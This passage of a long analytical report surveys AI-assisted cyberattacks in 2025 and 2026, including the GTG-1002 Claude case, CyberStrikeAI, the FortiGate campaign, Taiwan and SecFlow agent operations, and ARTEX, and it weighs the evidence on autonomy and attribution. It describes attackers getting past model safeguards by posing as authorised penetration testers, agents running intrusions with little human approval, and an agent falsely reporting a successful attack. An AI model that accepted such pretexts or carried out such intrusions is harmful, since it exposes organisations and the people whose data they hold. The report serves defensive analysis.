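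Klein's account of the framework weakens Anthropic's argument, at least for 2025, because a group with little skill could not easily have built the hardest part. Public frameworks have since made much of that work unnecessary. Metasploit is also an imperfect comparison, because its user has to understand each result and choose the next step, work that Claude took over.

Ars Technica asks how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people would have done better. Four successes in thirty attempts is about 13 percent. It is impossible to tell whether that is poor, because nobody knows how often human spies fail against comparable organisations. If one operator could make thirty attempts in the time a team would need for a few, the hackers may have found a low success rate acceptable.

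Many critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why Claude would give attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users have to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. This misreads the figure, which is an estimate of Claude's share of the work. Claude could have done 90 percent of the work while refusing often and failing at most of what it tried. A Stanford study cited by Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, provided separate evidence that an agent could do this sort of work. In the study, an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network.

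Some of the anger should have gone to the coverage, which overstated how autonomous the attack was. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* described a "fully automated" attack, and Hassan and Ernst wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation with no human involvement. But Klein told CyberScoop that the attack was not fully automatic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes it better in its headline, as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". Anthropic bears some responsibility, since a phrase like "largely executed without human intervention" encourages readers to think the attack was fully automated.

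Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made the criticism that has held up best. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done as well, where the model had gone wrong, or how often people had to step in. Klein and Graham later described the human decisions in more detail, but they did not publish logs, error rates or a comparison with ordinary automation. One can therefore accept that the campaign happened much as Anthropic describes it and still doubt that Claude was as useful as the percentage suggests.

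### The entry in MITRE ATT&CK

Forrester and djnn had both wanted a list of the hackers' techniques in MITRE ATT&CK terms, and MITRE has since provided one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists the campaign among the changes in version 19 of the catalogue, which started on 28 April 2026 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

MITRE's entry on the campaign lists about 25 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning to the use of stolen accounts. It makes the case easier to compare with others, but it is weak corroboration because MITRE cites Anthropic's own report for nearly all of it. MITRE seems to go further than that report in one place, where it lists the group's penetration-testing servers under a technique for hijacked servers. Anthropic's report mentions only dedicated testing systems.

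The ATT&CK entry includes the catalogue's technique for obtaining access to AI. But ATT&CK did not yet cover what an agent then does autonomously, as Anthropic objected in its 2026 analysis.

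## CyberStrikeAI: firewalls in 55 countries, Japanese companies and an internet provider

On 8 November 2025, a developer in China began putting a free framework called CyberStrikeAI on GitHub. Five days later, Anthropic made public the campaign by GTG-1002, which had to build its own framework before it could attack anyone. Over the year after CyberStrikeAI's release, investigators connected it with a campaign against firewall appliances, the probing of Japanese organisations and a break-in at an internet provider. The evidence for its role is much weaker in the firewall campaign than in the other two cases.

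### The software and its author

Most public knowledge of CyberStrikeAI's origins comes from *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a March 2026 report by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. The report quotes the project page, which advertises more than 100 security tools, a set of ready-made tester roles and an "intelligent orchestration engine" that coordinates the work. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), a user sets a broad goal through a web console. If a tool fails, an agent can change the tool's settings and try again without human approval.

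The console also manages web shells, which are small scripts that an intruder plants on a web server to send it commands later. CyberStrikeAI is therefore useful after a break-in as well as during one.

Like Hexstrike and Strix, CyberStrikeAI is meant for penetration testers, and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) quotes the usual warning against unauthorised use. The makers also advertised human oversight and an "auditable workspace". Testers need the records from such a workspace to show clients what happened, but the records are just as useful to an attacker with many targets.

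The author goes by Ed1s0nZ and has published other security software. PrivHunterAI and InfiltrateX both look for flaws that would give a user higher permissions than intended, and PrivHunterAI uses models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GPT to do so. Team Cymru considers the author's projects a sign of interest in exploitation, although one project it lists only puts invisible watermarks in documents.

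Team Cymru believes that Ed1s0nZ has "some ties" to the Chinese government, and gives two main reasons. On 19 December 2025, the developer submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, a collection of security tools run by the Chinese company Knownsec. According to earlier research that Team Cymru cites, Knownsec works for the Ministry of State Security and the army. On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ added a CNNVD award for contributions in 2024 to the GitHub profile. The CNNVD is China's national database of software flaws. The Ministry of State Security oversees it, and some researchers suspect that it lets the state collect zero-days before anyone else learns of them.

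Ed1s0nZ later deleted the mention of the award. Team Cymru first calls this "potentially" an attempt to cover up the tie, but by the end of its report says the deletion "points to an active effort" to do so. Nothing in between justifies the greater confidence. People remove things from their profiles for many reasons, though the timing may well have looked suspicious to an investigator.

The evidence shows that the developer dealt with organisations that serve the ministry, but not that the ministry ordered CyberStrikeAI or paid for it. An award for reporting flaws is also fairly normal for a Chinese security researcher. Team Cymru sees a "high likelihood" that Chinese state-sponsored groups may use the tool, but no Chinese state group is known to be behind any of the three cases below. Once the software was free to download, the developer's contacts were weak evidence of who was using it.

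Few servers seem to have run CyberStrikeAI when it first appeared. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru counted 21 servers running it, including nine in China, six in Singapore and one in Hong Kong. Team Cymru calls this a sharp increase in "operational usage", but it only counted installations. A scan from outside cannot show whether a server running the software belongs to a penetration tester, a student or a criminal.

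### More than 600 firewall appliances in five weeks

One of the 21 servers was in Switzerland, and its user was attacking companies around the world. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the campaign in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026). Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGates, which are firewalls made by the US company Fortinet. AWS says they were in "more than 55 countries", while The Hacker News (2026) reported 55.

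The number of victims may be quite different from the number of compromised devices. AWS found clusters of FortiGates that each seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a managed service provider, a company that runs networks for others. This means there were fewer victims than devices, but a break-in at a service provider may also endanger its customers. Compromised devices were especially common in South and Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa and Northern Europe. The attacker does not appear to have preferred any industry.

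The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate management pages and tried common passwords on them. The owners of the breached devices had left these pages open to the internet, protected only by a weak or reused password. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the FortiGates. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped most of these break-ins.

A firewall appliance is a good place to start an intrusion because its configuration file describes the network behind it. The files the attacker copied contained the network's layout, the firewall's rules and recoverable passwords, including some for the VPN, the encrypted connection employees use to reach the network from home. The attacker used scripts written with AI to sort the files, then logged in much as an employee would.

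Once inside, the attacker ran a home-made reconnaissance program that sorted the victim's networks by size, searched them for important machines and produced a ranked list of targets. The server that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and passwords, is high on such a list. The attacker took over Active Directory at several organisations and extracted the complete database of login details. In at least one case, the main administrator's password was weak or the same as one in the firewall's configuration.

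From there the attacker tried to reach other machines, especially backup servers. These usually hold powerful logins, and an extortionist who can destroy the backups leaves the victim with little choice but to pay. AWS therefore thinks the attacker was probably preparing to use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It does not report that the attacker ever did so, and the figure of "more than 600" counts only initial access.

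The attacker did badly against well-defended targets. The attacker's notes, which AWS was able to read, record repeated failures because the victim had already fixed the flaw, had closed the necessary connection or was running a version that the attack did not fit. The notes on one organisation that the attacker had broken into describe its key systems as "well-protected". In such cases the attacker gave up and moved on to easier victims.

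AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but could not fix a failed attack or improvise when a network differed from the plan. The AI's plans were technically accurate, according to AWS, so the models supplied knowledge the attacker lacked, but a person still had to carry out the plans.

### What the models did for the attacker

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS does not name. One wrote most of the software and the plans, and another helped when the attacker had trouble getting further into a network. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of a current victim's network, with working logins, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems. AWS does not report whether the plan worked.

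The plans included estimates of how long each step would take and how likely it was to succeed. Some cited academic research on AI agents for hacking, from which AWS infers that the attacker was following the field. AWS also found many scripts, which it attributes to AI partly because their comments merely repeated function names and more care had gone into formatting the output than into making the programs work. A poor human programmer might write similar scripts, but the AI-generated attack plans on the server make AWS's explanation more likely.

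AWS concludes that a single person or a very small group achieved what would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the collection of tools but less convincing for the break-ins, because criminals automated password guessing across thousands of devices long before language models existed. AI probably made more difference afterwards, when the attacker had the configuration files of several hundred unfamiliar networks and needed to find out what was in them.

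There is little evidence of the attacker's identity, but it is consistent. The notes were in Russian. The attacker's low skill and indiscriminate choice of victims suggest a financial motive, and AWS knows of no connection to a state-sponsored group. AWS found the case during routine monitoring because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. It shared technical traces with partners and published two internet addresses, but warned that traces of the tools would not help much because penetration testers use the same tools.

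Based on AWS's evidence, this case ranks as advice on the scale of autonomy, although the models gave a very large amount of it. They wrote code and plans, which the attacker executed.

### CyberStrikeAI on the attacker's server

Team Cymru made the connection to CyberStrikeAI, which AWS does not mention. It looked up one of the two addresses and found a CyberStrikeAI banner there, a line of text with which a program identifies itself to any computer that connects to it. Team Cymru also had records of traffic between that address and a FortiGate. Such records show which machines exchanged data and when, but not what they exchanged.

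Somebody was running CyberStrikeAI on a machine that, according to AWS, the attacker used for scanning and breaking in. This is good evidence that the attacker had the software, but weak evidence that the software broke into anything, because the attacker's scripts could have produced the same traffic to a FortiGate while CyberStrikeAI sat idle.

The dates are also inconclusive. Team Cymru began counting CyberStrikeAI servers on 20 January and last saw the software at this address on 30 January, so its sightings all fall in an eleven-day part of the 39-day campaign. The software may have run for longer, because scans can miss things, but the attacker may equally have stopped using it after a week or two.

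AWS's description of the attacker fits the second possibility better. Somebody with a working set of agents probably wouldn't have needed written instructions for each step, or been so helpless when a step failed. But an attacker who read research on AI hacking agents might well install one. AWS may also have seen CyberStrikeAI among the files and chosen not to name it.

Others soon described the link as an established fact. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, wrote in *CyberStrikeAI uses artificial intelligence to launch automated attacks against Fortinet systems* that investigators had revealed the use of an AI tool "to automate these attacks". The website Cyberwarzone placed CyberStrikeAI "at the center of this operation" and named Claude and DeepSeek as the AI services involved. In its account, AWS named neither service and did not describe CyberStrikeAI as central to the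 operation. Team Cymru's own finding is narrower than INCIBE's or Cyberwarzone's version, and more reliable.

### Three operations against Japan

In the autumn of 2026, a series of Japanese organisations announced that data had leaked from their web systems, and many people blamed AI. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) tested that explanation on three attackers. Other investigators had already found ARTEX, a testing framework, in attacks on Japan and South Korea. The study confirmed that attackers were using AI against Japanese targets, but their use of it varied so much that "AI attack" was not a very informative label.

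The researchers, Bakuei Matsukawa and Joseph C Chen of TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, could see in unusual detail how each of the three attackers had worked, because all three had left their working servers exposed. The servers held tools, target lists, results and the history of the commands the attackers had typed.

The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the activity took place within a short period in October and that 44 agents divided the work. They handled every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance and the search for flaws to exploitation, control of compromised machines, data theft and the final report. The system could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese, presumably to trick people into entering their passwords.

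The count of 44 agents measures how finely the work was divided. The agents may all have been the same model with different instructions, and CyberStrikeAI comes with predefined roles. Knowing which AI models the attackers used would tell us more about what the agents could do, but TrendAI does not have that information.

TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, that were targets of what it calls "validation activity", in which the system checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. The number is not a count of break-ins, although such a check may involve a brief intrusion, as with Strix. The same operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

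Each of the 19 had its own report, in the same format and with an index of the evidence, much like the reports a penetration tester prepares for a client. TrendAI infers that the platform produced them as part of a fixed process, because a person would have left untidier notes. That seems right, and it is stronger evidence of automation than anything in the FortiGate case.

It is less clear how much the operator supervised. Somebody installed the platform and presumably chose the targets, and CyberStrikeAI allows for human approval along the way. TrendAI calls the case "AI-driven" and says the system covered the entire process. On the scale of autonomy, the case best fits execution with human approval at a few points, but no one has published a count of how often, if ever, a person stepped in.

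A person led the second operation, which lasted 24 days in August and September, and a language model helped with plans and tools. In one intrusion, the attacker got into a server running a geographic information system, which stores data by location, by using a default login that the server's owner had never changed. The attacker stole land-registry and commercial records, Windows logins and e-mail data.

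The second attacker also targeted servers that run AI models for other people, apparently to get a lot of computing capacity cheaply. Attackers who depend on language models need access to them, which gives them a reason to attack AI services.

The third operator hardly used AI, and traces of it appeared only in the scripts and tools. TrendAI describes the operator as experienced, with established routines for automating the work and keeping evidence. Between January and October 2026, the operator ran at least six campaigns against Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha devices at the edge of company networks, getting in through a published flaw, a management function or a password from a configuration file. The target lists for one type of server also included organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

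TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations had a common operator. Together, they show why it is hard to rank attackers by how much AI they use. The theft described in detail happened in the second case, where a person was in charge, and the longest series of campaigns was in the third, where AI did the least. The system with 44 agents was active only briefly and might have become more dangerous with time. Its advantage was that it could check many organisations equally thoroughly in a few days.

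All three still depended on ordinary carelessness. Trend Micro stresses that attackers got in as they always had, through outdated systems on the open internet and faulty settings. TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers more capacity, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The FortiGate campaign nine months earlier had also relied on such weaknesses. The extra capacity does matter for any organisation that had been safe mainly because no attacker had got round to trying it.

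### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

In the Microsoft report *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, published on 1 December 2026, Maniath and Jasmin describe an intrusion into the network of an internet service provider that Microsoft does not name. It started on a Linux web server running an application written specially for the provider.

Microsoft timed the events from the first command it recovered. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the opening commands established what kind of machine it was, which account the attacker controlled and what restrictions applied. The attacker then went straight to the parts of the application that handled database access, which contained login details, rather than surveying the whole server first as intruders often do.

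About seven minutes after the first command, the attacker was querying the provider's subscriber records, which included names, addresses, telephone numbers, account numbers, connection locations and customer equipment. By minute 13, the attacker had placed web shells on three more servers. The attacker had found a file upload function in one of the connected applications and reused it on each machine.

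Decipher quotes Microsoft's caution that the timings do not include "any preparation before the first event", so the reconnaissance may have taken days. The seven minutes run only to the first query and do not cover exfiltration. Even so, few companies could notice an intruder and react in that time. The intrusion was contained within a few hours, which is quick by normal standards but was far too late to keep the attacker away from the subscriber data.

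The operation collected data, spread to neighbouring servers and arranged a way to communicate with the outside at the same time. Direct connections out of the network had failed, so within minutes the attacker set up one of the compromised servers, which had better access, to relay traffic for the others. When stages overlap like this, defenders can rely less on the usual order, in which lateral movement comes before data collection. Here the data queries started first, so a security team that discovered the lateral movement would have been too late to prevent the first queries.

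The way the operation handled failures is better evidence that a language model was involved than its speed or the overlap. As in the GTG-1002 case, neither is proof on its own. After a failed login, the attacker tried again with a different account, service name or route. When a program for reading results failed because of differences in spacing and capital letters, the attacker fixed it. The attacker also tested another home-made tool against a simulated reply before using it.

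The data collection was similar. It began with the structure of the database, then moved to counts and small samples, and only then combined subscriber details from several sets of records. A skilled person would work in much the same way, but would struggle to do it within minutes while running two other jobs. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign, who did not know what to do whenever a plan failed, could not have done it at all.

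Microsoft connected the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised servers were communicating with an internet address where a CyberStrikeAI console was running. This is the same type of evidence as in the FortiGate case, where the software was on a machine that attacked firewalls. It is stronger here because one would expect such communication if the attacker was controlling the servers from the machine that hosted the console.

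Microsoft writes that the link to the console "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI shared the work. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not call the operation fully autonomous. Decipher, however, writes that the operation "autonomously" set up the internal relay. An agent may well have set up the relay, but a person at the console could have told it to.

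Human involvement in the intrusion therefore fell somewhere between directing each step and giving approval at a few points. The pace makes the second more likely, since a person choosing every action could hardly have kept up.

### Seven similar intrusions, and a change of framework

Microsoft suspects that attackers used similar tools in seven other intrusions. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) lists the victims by type: a government organisation, a retailer, a telecommunications and payments provider, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a company that hosts websites. Microsoft recognised the same habits in all seven intrusions but cannot definitively attribute the intrusions to a single attacker.

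Similar methods are a weak basis for attributing attacks when anyone can download the same framework. Two unrelated attackers who give CyberStrikeAI similar goals may leave similar traces, because the software and the model determine much of how the work is done. Investigators have long identified groups partly by their methods, which will be harder if many groups let the same few programs run their attacks. For now, the seven cases are best counted as suspected uses of AI agents in which both the tool and the attacker are uncertain.

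In the month before Microsoft's report, the attacker behind the internet-provider case replaced CyberStrikeAI at that address with a modified copy of ARTEX called "Hounded". The attacker kept the same infrastructure and evidently did not depend on one framework.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026, so it already owned the software when the October operation against Japanese organisations took place. In late November, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version because of the abuse and removed it from GitHub.

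By then, The Hacker News reports, the project had more than 1,300 forks (copies that other people can develop further), and some independent ones remain online. ThreatBook could only advise people not to trust them. The advice is sensible for testers, since anyone can hide malicious code in a copy, but it will not deter many criminals.

The Russian security company Kaspersky had meanwhile reported another campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after they had broken in, and went from reconnaissance to control of the victims' entire Windows domain, which the FortiGate attacker had also sought. Kaspersky's researchers wrote that the program left on a victim's machine "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". If that is accurate, the agent was making at least some of the decisions about where to go next.

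Italy's and Switzerland's cybersecurity agencies warned about automated attacks in the same month, naming CyberStrikeAI alongside ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. The Italian agency said that such agents could combine several minor weaknesses into one serious attack and write malicious code on the spot to get past a computer's defences. It thought that even attackers "with little structure" could now achieve results that used to require skilled people. The FortiGate attacker had been a rather poor example of this in February, because they used AI heavily but had little success against prepared targets.

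## China-linked agent campaigns against governments in Asia

Between 1 and 4 July 2026, up to eight AI agents at a time broke into government systems in Taiwan. The operator built the attack framework from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out all kinds of tasks on a computer, rather than using a ready-made one such as CyberStrikeAI. In July and September, the security company Hunt.io published two other cases in which Chinese-speaking hackers used commercial AI models in intrusions across Asia. In November, Google reported that a China-linked group was developing its own attack framework. The Chinese state's role in these cases is much less certain than some headlines suggest.

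### Four days in Taiwan

Dream, an Israeli company that sells security to governments, published the Taiwan case on 12 August. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that Dream recovered a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files from the operation. Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's government, citing a person familiar with the matter. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, according to Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*.

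Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how the agents started from a single government portal, mapped 21 connected systems and took over 85 accounts. They stole more than 2,500 personnel records, which Blanchard and Satter say came from the justice ministry. They also gained a foothold in a government web application and reached a government e-mail system.

Accounts differ on how much further they got. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter write only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses. Until someone publishes evidence of a break-in at the agency, it is safer to rely on the narrower account.

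The agents got in through known types of weakness, including a user database that required no login and passwords based on employees' ID numbers. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck as saying the agents "invented nothing new" to run the intrusion. Guessing passwords that follow a pattern does not require AI, so the 85 accounts may be less impressive than they sound.

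The system chose its next step through what Dream calls "Learning Cycles", a process unlike anything the FortiGate attacker had. It searched public databases and security research for methods that suited the target, estimated each method's chance of success and moved agents to the most promising ones. When a route failed, another agent looked online for new information and devised a different approach.

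Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed. This should have removed some invented results of the kind that troubled GTG-1002, but Dream's figures still come from files the agents produced. The archive evidently contains some of the stolen data, because Dream could tell which Chinese script the data was in. The theft is therefore hard to doubt, but the accuracy of the totals depends on how carefully Dream checked the agents' records.

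### Manual work alongside the agents

Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, writes that the case looks like the first "fully autonomous" hacking operation against a government. SecureWorld's headline, *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, presents this as confirmed. Lagonsin more modestly describes agents that changed tactics and checked their findings without human direction at each step. Agents in the GTG-1002 campaign also worked this way for long stretches, though people made the important decisions.

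Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs contradicted the stronger claim on 13 August, when it said that hackers overseas had combined manual work with AI agents "such as Open Claw" in attacks on government agencies in July. The month, targets and software all match, so the ministry was almost certainly describing the same operation, perhaps along with others. It could draw on records from the agencies' systems, which may show manual work that left no trace in the AI agents' files. It did not say which parts of the attacks people had carried out.

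Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, similarly told Reuters that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective, and that "a capable operator" was in charge. The agents worked in 12 waves, and a person could have reviewed the results between waves, though this is a guess. The case fits best under execution with human approval at a few points. Four months later, Google announced the first attack it had identified without a human in the loop, so it evidently either did not regard the Taiwan case as an earlier example or did not have the evidence to judge.

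Lagonsin does not name the models but says they were publicly available. The operators got around the models' safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised penetration test, the same pretext GTG-1002 had used.

It is also unclear who noticed the intrusion first. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* cites the Financial Times' report that Dream did, and the ministry's statement that its own monitoring unit detected the attacks in July. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began sending alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last wave, which was too late to stop the theft but may have helped other agencies.

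### Claude Code with a Chinese model

Hunt.io's first case came from a server that the attackers had left open to the internet in June 2026. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Hunt.io found the server while looking for machines connected with TencShell, malware that the security company Cato Networks had described a month earlier. The server held 2,431 files, including victims' source code, copies of login pages and attack notes in Chinese.

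In this operation, the intruders broke into the Thai government system through SQL injection and took employees' names, positions and national ID numbers. In Afghanistan they broke into a government application for citizens' complaints and stole its source code and database passwords. Hunt.io points out that such complaints would show a foreign government where unrest was growing and who was involved.

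Hunt.io's summary also lists Taiwan among the countries whose government systems the attackers exploited, but the two Taiwanese break-ins it describes were at companies, a chemical manufacturer and a maker of telecommunications equipment. The attackers conducted only reconnaissance against eight other Taiwanese companies, including shipping lines and drone makers. Hunt.io found no break-ins in the United States, where the attackers scanned two NASA addresses and copied web pages of the D.C. Council and a Pennsylvania county, apparently for phishing. Some of the copies were unfinished.

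According to Hunt.io, Claude Code ran the tools and kept the work going from one session to the next, while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, did the reasoning. Hunt.io calls this a split between two models, but Claude Code is a program that can run on another company's model, so Claude models may not have taken part. In that case, Anthropic would have seen little or nothing of the attacks, and banning Claude accounts would not have stopped them.

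The AI reworked attacks that had failed and built the phishing pages, following written instructions to test and improve them. A person had added test entries to the Thai database by hand, and the inconsistent file names suggest that several operators worked independently. Hunt.io does not report how often they intervened. They seem to have directed most of the AI's work step by step, although the phishing pages may have needed less supervision.

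### SecFlow: six countries and one persistent mistake

Hunt.io delayed publishing its second case until 3 September so that national response teams could warn the victims. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a separate campaign that used different servers and tools and affected six countries. The operator's attack framework, SecFlow, turned short objectives into tasks for specialised agents. The agents could run on Claude, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, and the operator could switch models without rewriting the tasks.

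Requests to some of these models went through the operator's own relays. A related site ran software that pools several AI subscriptions behind one address. Hunt.io notes that such software has legitimate uses, but that people also use it to hide account sharing or avoid regional restrictions. Like UNC5673's account pool, such an arrangement makes losing a single account fairly unimportant.

The deepest intrusion hit the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The attacker moved from a public web application to internal database servers, collected Windows logins and created an account with high permissions. The stolen data included 822 staff account records and a report containing patient information. The attacker also tried to become administrator of the web server, but Hunt.io does not report that the attempt succeeded.

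Two other victims also appear to be in mainland China. One was an education platform that runs AI assistants. The operator took students' conversations and the keys to the platform's AI services, then used some of those keys to run a model at the platform's expense. The other was a university's campus-card system, where the operator gained full control of the database.

Outside China the results were less clear. The operator prepared an attack on the historical archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties. The operator also had a program for controlling a web shell at Indonesia's foreign ministry, which suggests but does not prove an earlier break-in there. Other targets were in the Vietnamese city of Da Nang. In Afghanistan, the operator scanned a telecommunications company's network for services including one that carries text messages.

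It is hard to tell how much of the Fengtai intrusion the agents carried out. The evidence for it was on a different server from SecFlow, and Hunt.io attributes some steps to "the operator" and others to "the agent" without explaining the difference. Hunt.io concludes that, in general, the AI "organized the work", while the break-ins depended on conventional scripts, published attack code and stolen logins.

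In one episode, an agent reported without adequate evidence that an attack on a server had succeeded. SecFlow stored the claim and passed it to other agents, which received follow-up tasks based on it. More than 27 further tests failed, yet the agents kept receiving these tasks. This happened even though SecFlow's written instructions required reproducible proof before an agent could accept a finding.

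Probably nobody was watching that task, because a person reading the results would surely have given up well before the 27th failure. The operator set the objectives and let the agents use most tools without asking. The agents therefore carried out at least the SecFlow part of the campaign with human approval at a few points, and perhaps with very little approval.

### A framework for probable espionage

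Otto devotes one sentence to the China-linked group in Google's November report. Google saw the group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Otto does not name the group, the model or any victims, and he describes no intrusion that could be placed on the scale of autonomy. He also reports that Google observed the public frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI being used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, but he does not connect that activity with the group.

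### The evidence for state involvement

All the attackers in Dream's and Hunt.io's cases left traces in Chinese. In the Taiwan case, the messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan, which suggests that the operator was not Taiwanese. But a language model's output is usually in the language of its instructions, so many Chinese notes may reflect one person's choice of language.

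A case from the same month shows that language and software are weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a Chinese-speaking attacker using a DeepSeek model and Hermes to break into systems in Asia. The attacker was one person working under aliases, yet the language, the region and one of the two agent programs are the same as in the Taiwan case.

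The targets are better evidence, at least in Taiwan, because personnel files from a justice ministry, a nuclear safety agency and energy companies would all interest an intelligence service. Taiwan's National Security Bureau also counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, though many of those must have been trivial. China is therefore the obvious suspect, but Dream has not linked the operation to a state or a known group, and the ministry's statement mentioned only an "overseas source". China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters, so there is no denial in this case, unlike in the GTG-1002 case.

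In Hunt.io's June case, the attackers targeted citizens' complaints, shipping lines and drone makers, all of which would be useful to a government. They also targeted payment and billing companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, which looks more like crime, although some groups do both government work and crime.

The technical evidence is also thin. The servers were in Hong Kong, where anyone can rent one. Cato Networks had only suspected that TencShell, which derives from a freely available program, was linked to China, and Hunt.io could not confirm that the malware it found was a version of TencShell. Hunt.io concluded that the activity was consistent with attackers based in China but declined to name a group. Deepwatch, another security company, overstated this conclusion when it summarised Hunt.io's report as an attribution "with high confidence" to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators.

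The evidence for state involvement is weakest in the SecFlow campaign. Indonesia's foreign ministry and the Kuomintang's archives are plausible targets for Chinese intelligence, but a Beijing district government is a strange one. The operator seems more likely to be an independent hacker, or a contractor who works for the state and also takes other jobs. The shared servers and the recurring username "Nie" link the five workspaces to each other but not to a government. The evidence supports nothing more specific than Hunt.io's own description, "a Chinese-speaking operator".

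Otto does not give Google's evidence for calling the framework builders a "China-nexus" group. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) reports the security company TeamT5's finding that experienced operators in Chinese state-linked groups use Chinese models with limited safeguards to automate reconnaissance and write malware. This makes state involvement in the other cases more plausible but does not identify who carried them out.

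A campaign against many well-chosen organisations used to give investigators another clue, because it implied a team and a budget. Amir Becker, Dream's chief strategy officer, told Lagonsin's publication that "the limit on an operation like this used to be people". If Becker is right, the size of the Taiwan operation is now weak evidence of government involvement. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

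## ARTEX: a public testing tool used by criminals and states

A single hacker may also have been behind a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese framework for penetration testing, and took the data of about 67,000 people. Within weeks, Microsoft and the US security company CrowdStrike had linked ARTEX to espionage against hundreds of organisations. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November.

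### Release, misuse and withdrawal

A developer who goes by Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The FBI's November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dates the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. Greig also reports that The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer's stated purpose was authorised security testing, limited to systems the owner has agreed to let the tester attack.

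The FBI describes the adoption of ARTEX as rapid. An estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users bookmarked it within ten weeks, a slightly slower rate than Hexstrike's average over its first half-year. But ARTEX reached serious attackers quickly. Its users were stealing bank customers' data within about three months of its release, whereas the early evidence of Hexstrike's misuse was mostly forum posts. The FBI traces malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still writing that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

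CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on 7 October. The next day, the developer published a statement saying that malicious people had abused the tool and denying any responsibility for their crimes. According to the FBI, the code was removed from GitHub that same day.

By the time of ARTEX's withdrawal, other people had made copies, some adapted to local needs, and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO existed. On 17 October, nine days after the withdrawal, a state-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda started using ARTEX.

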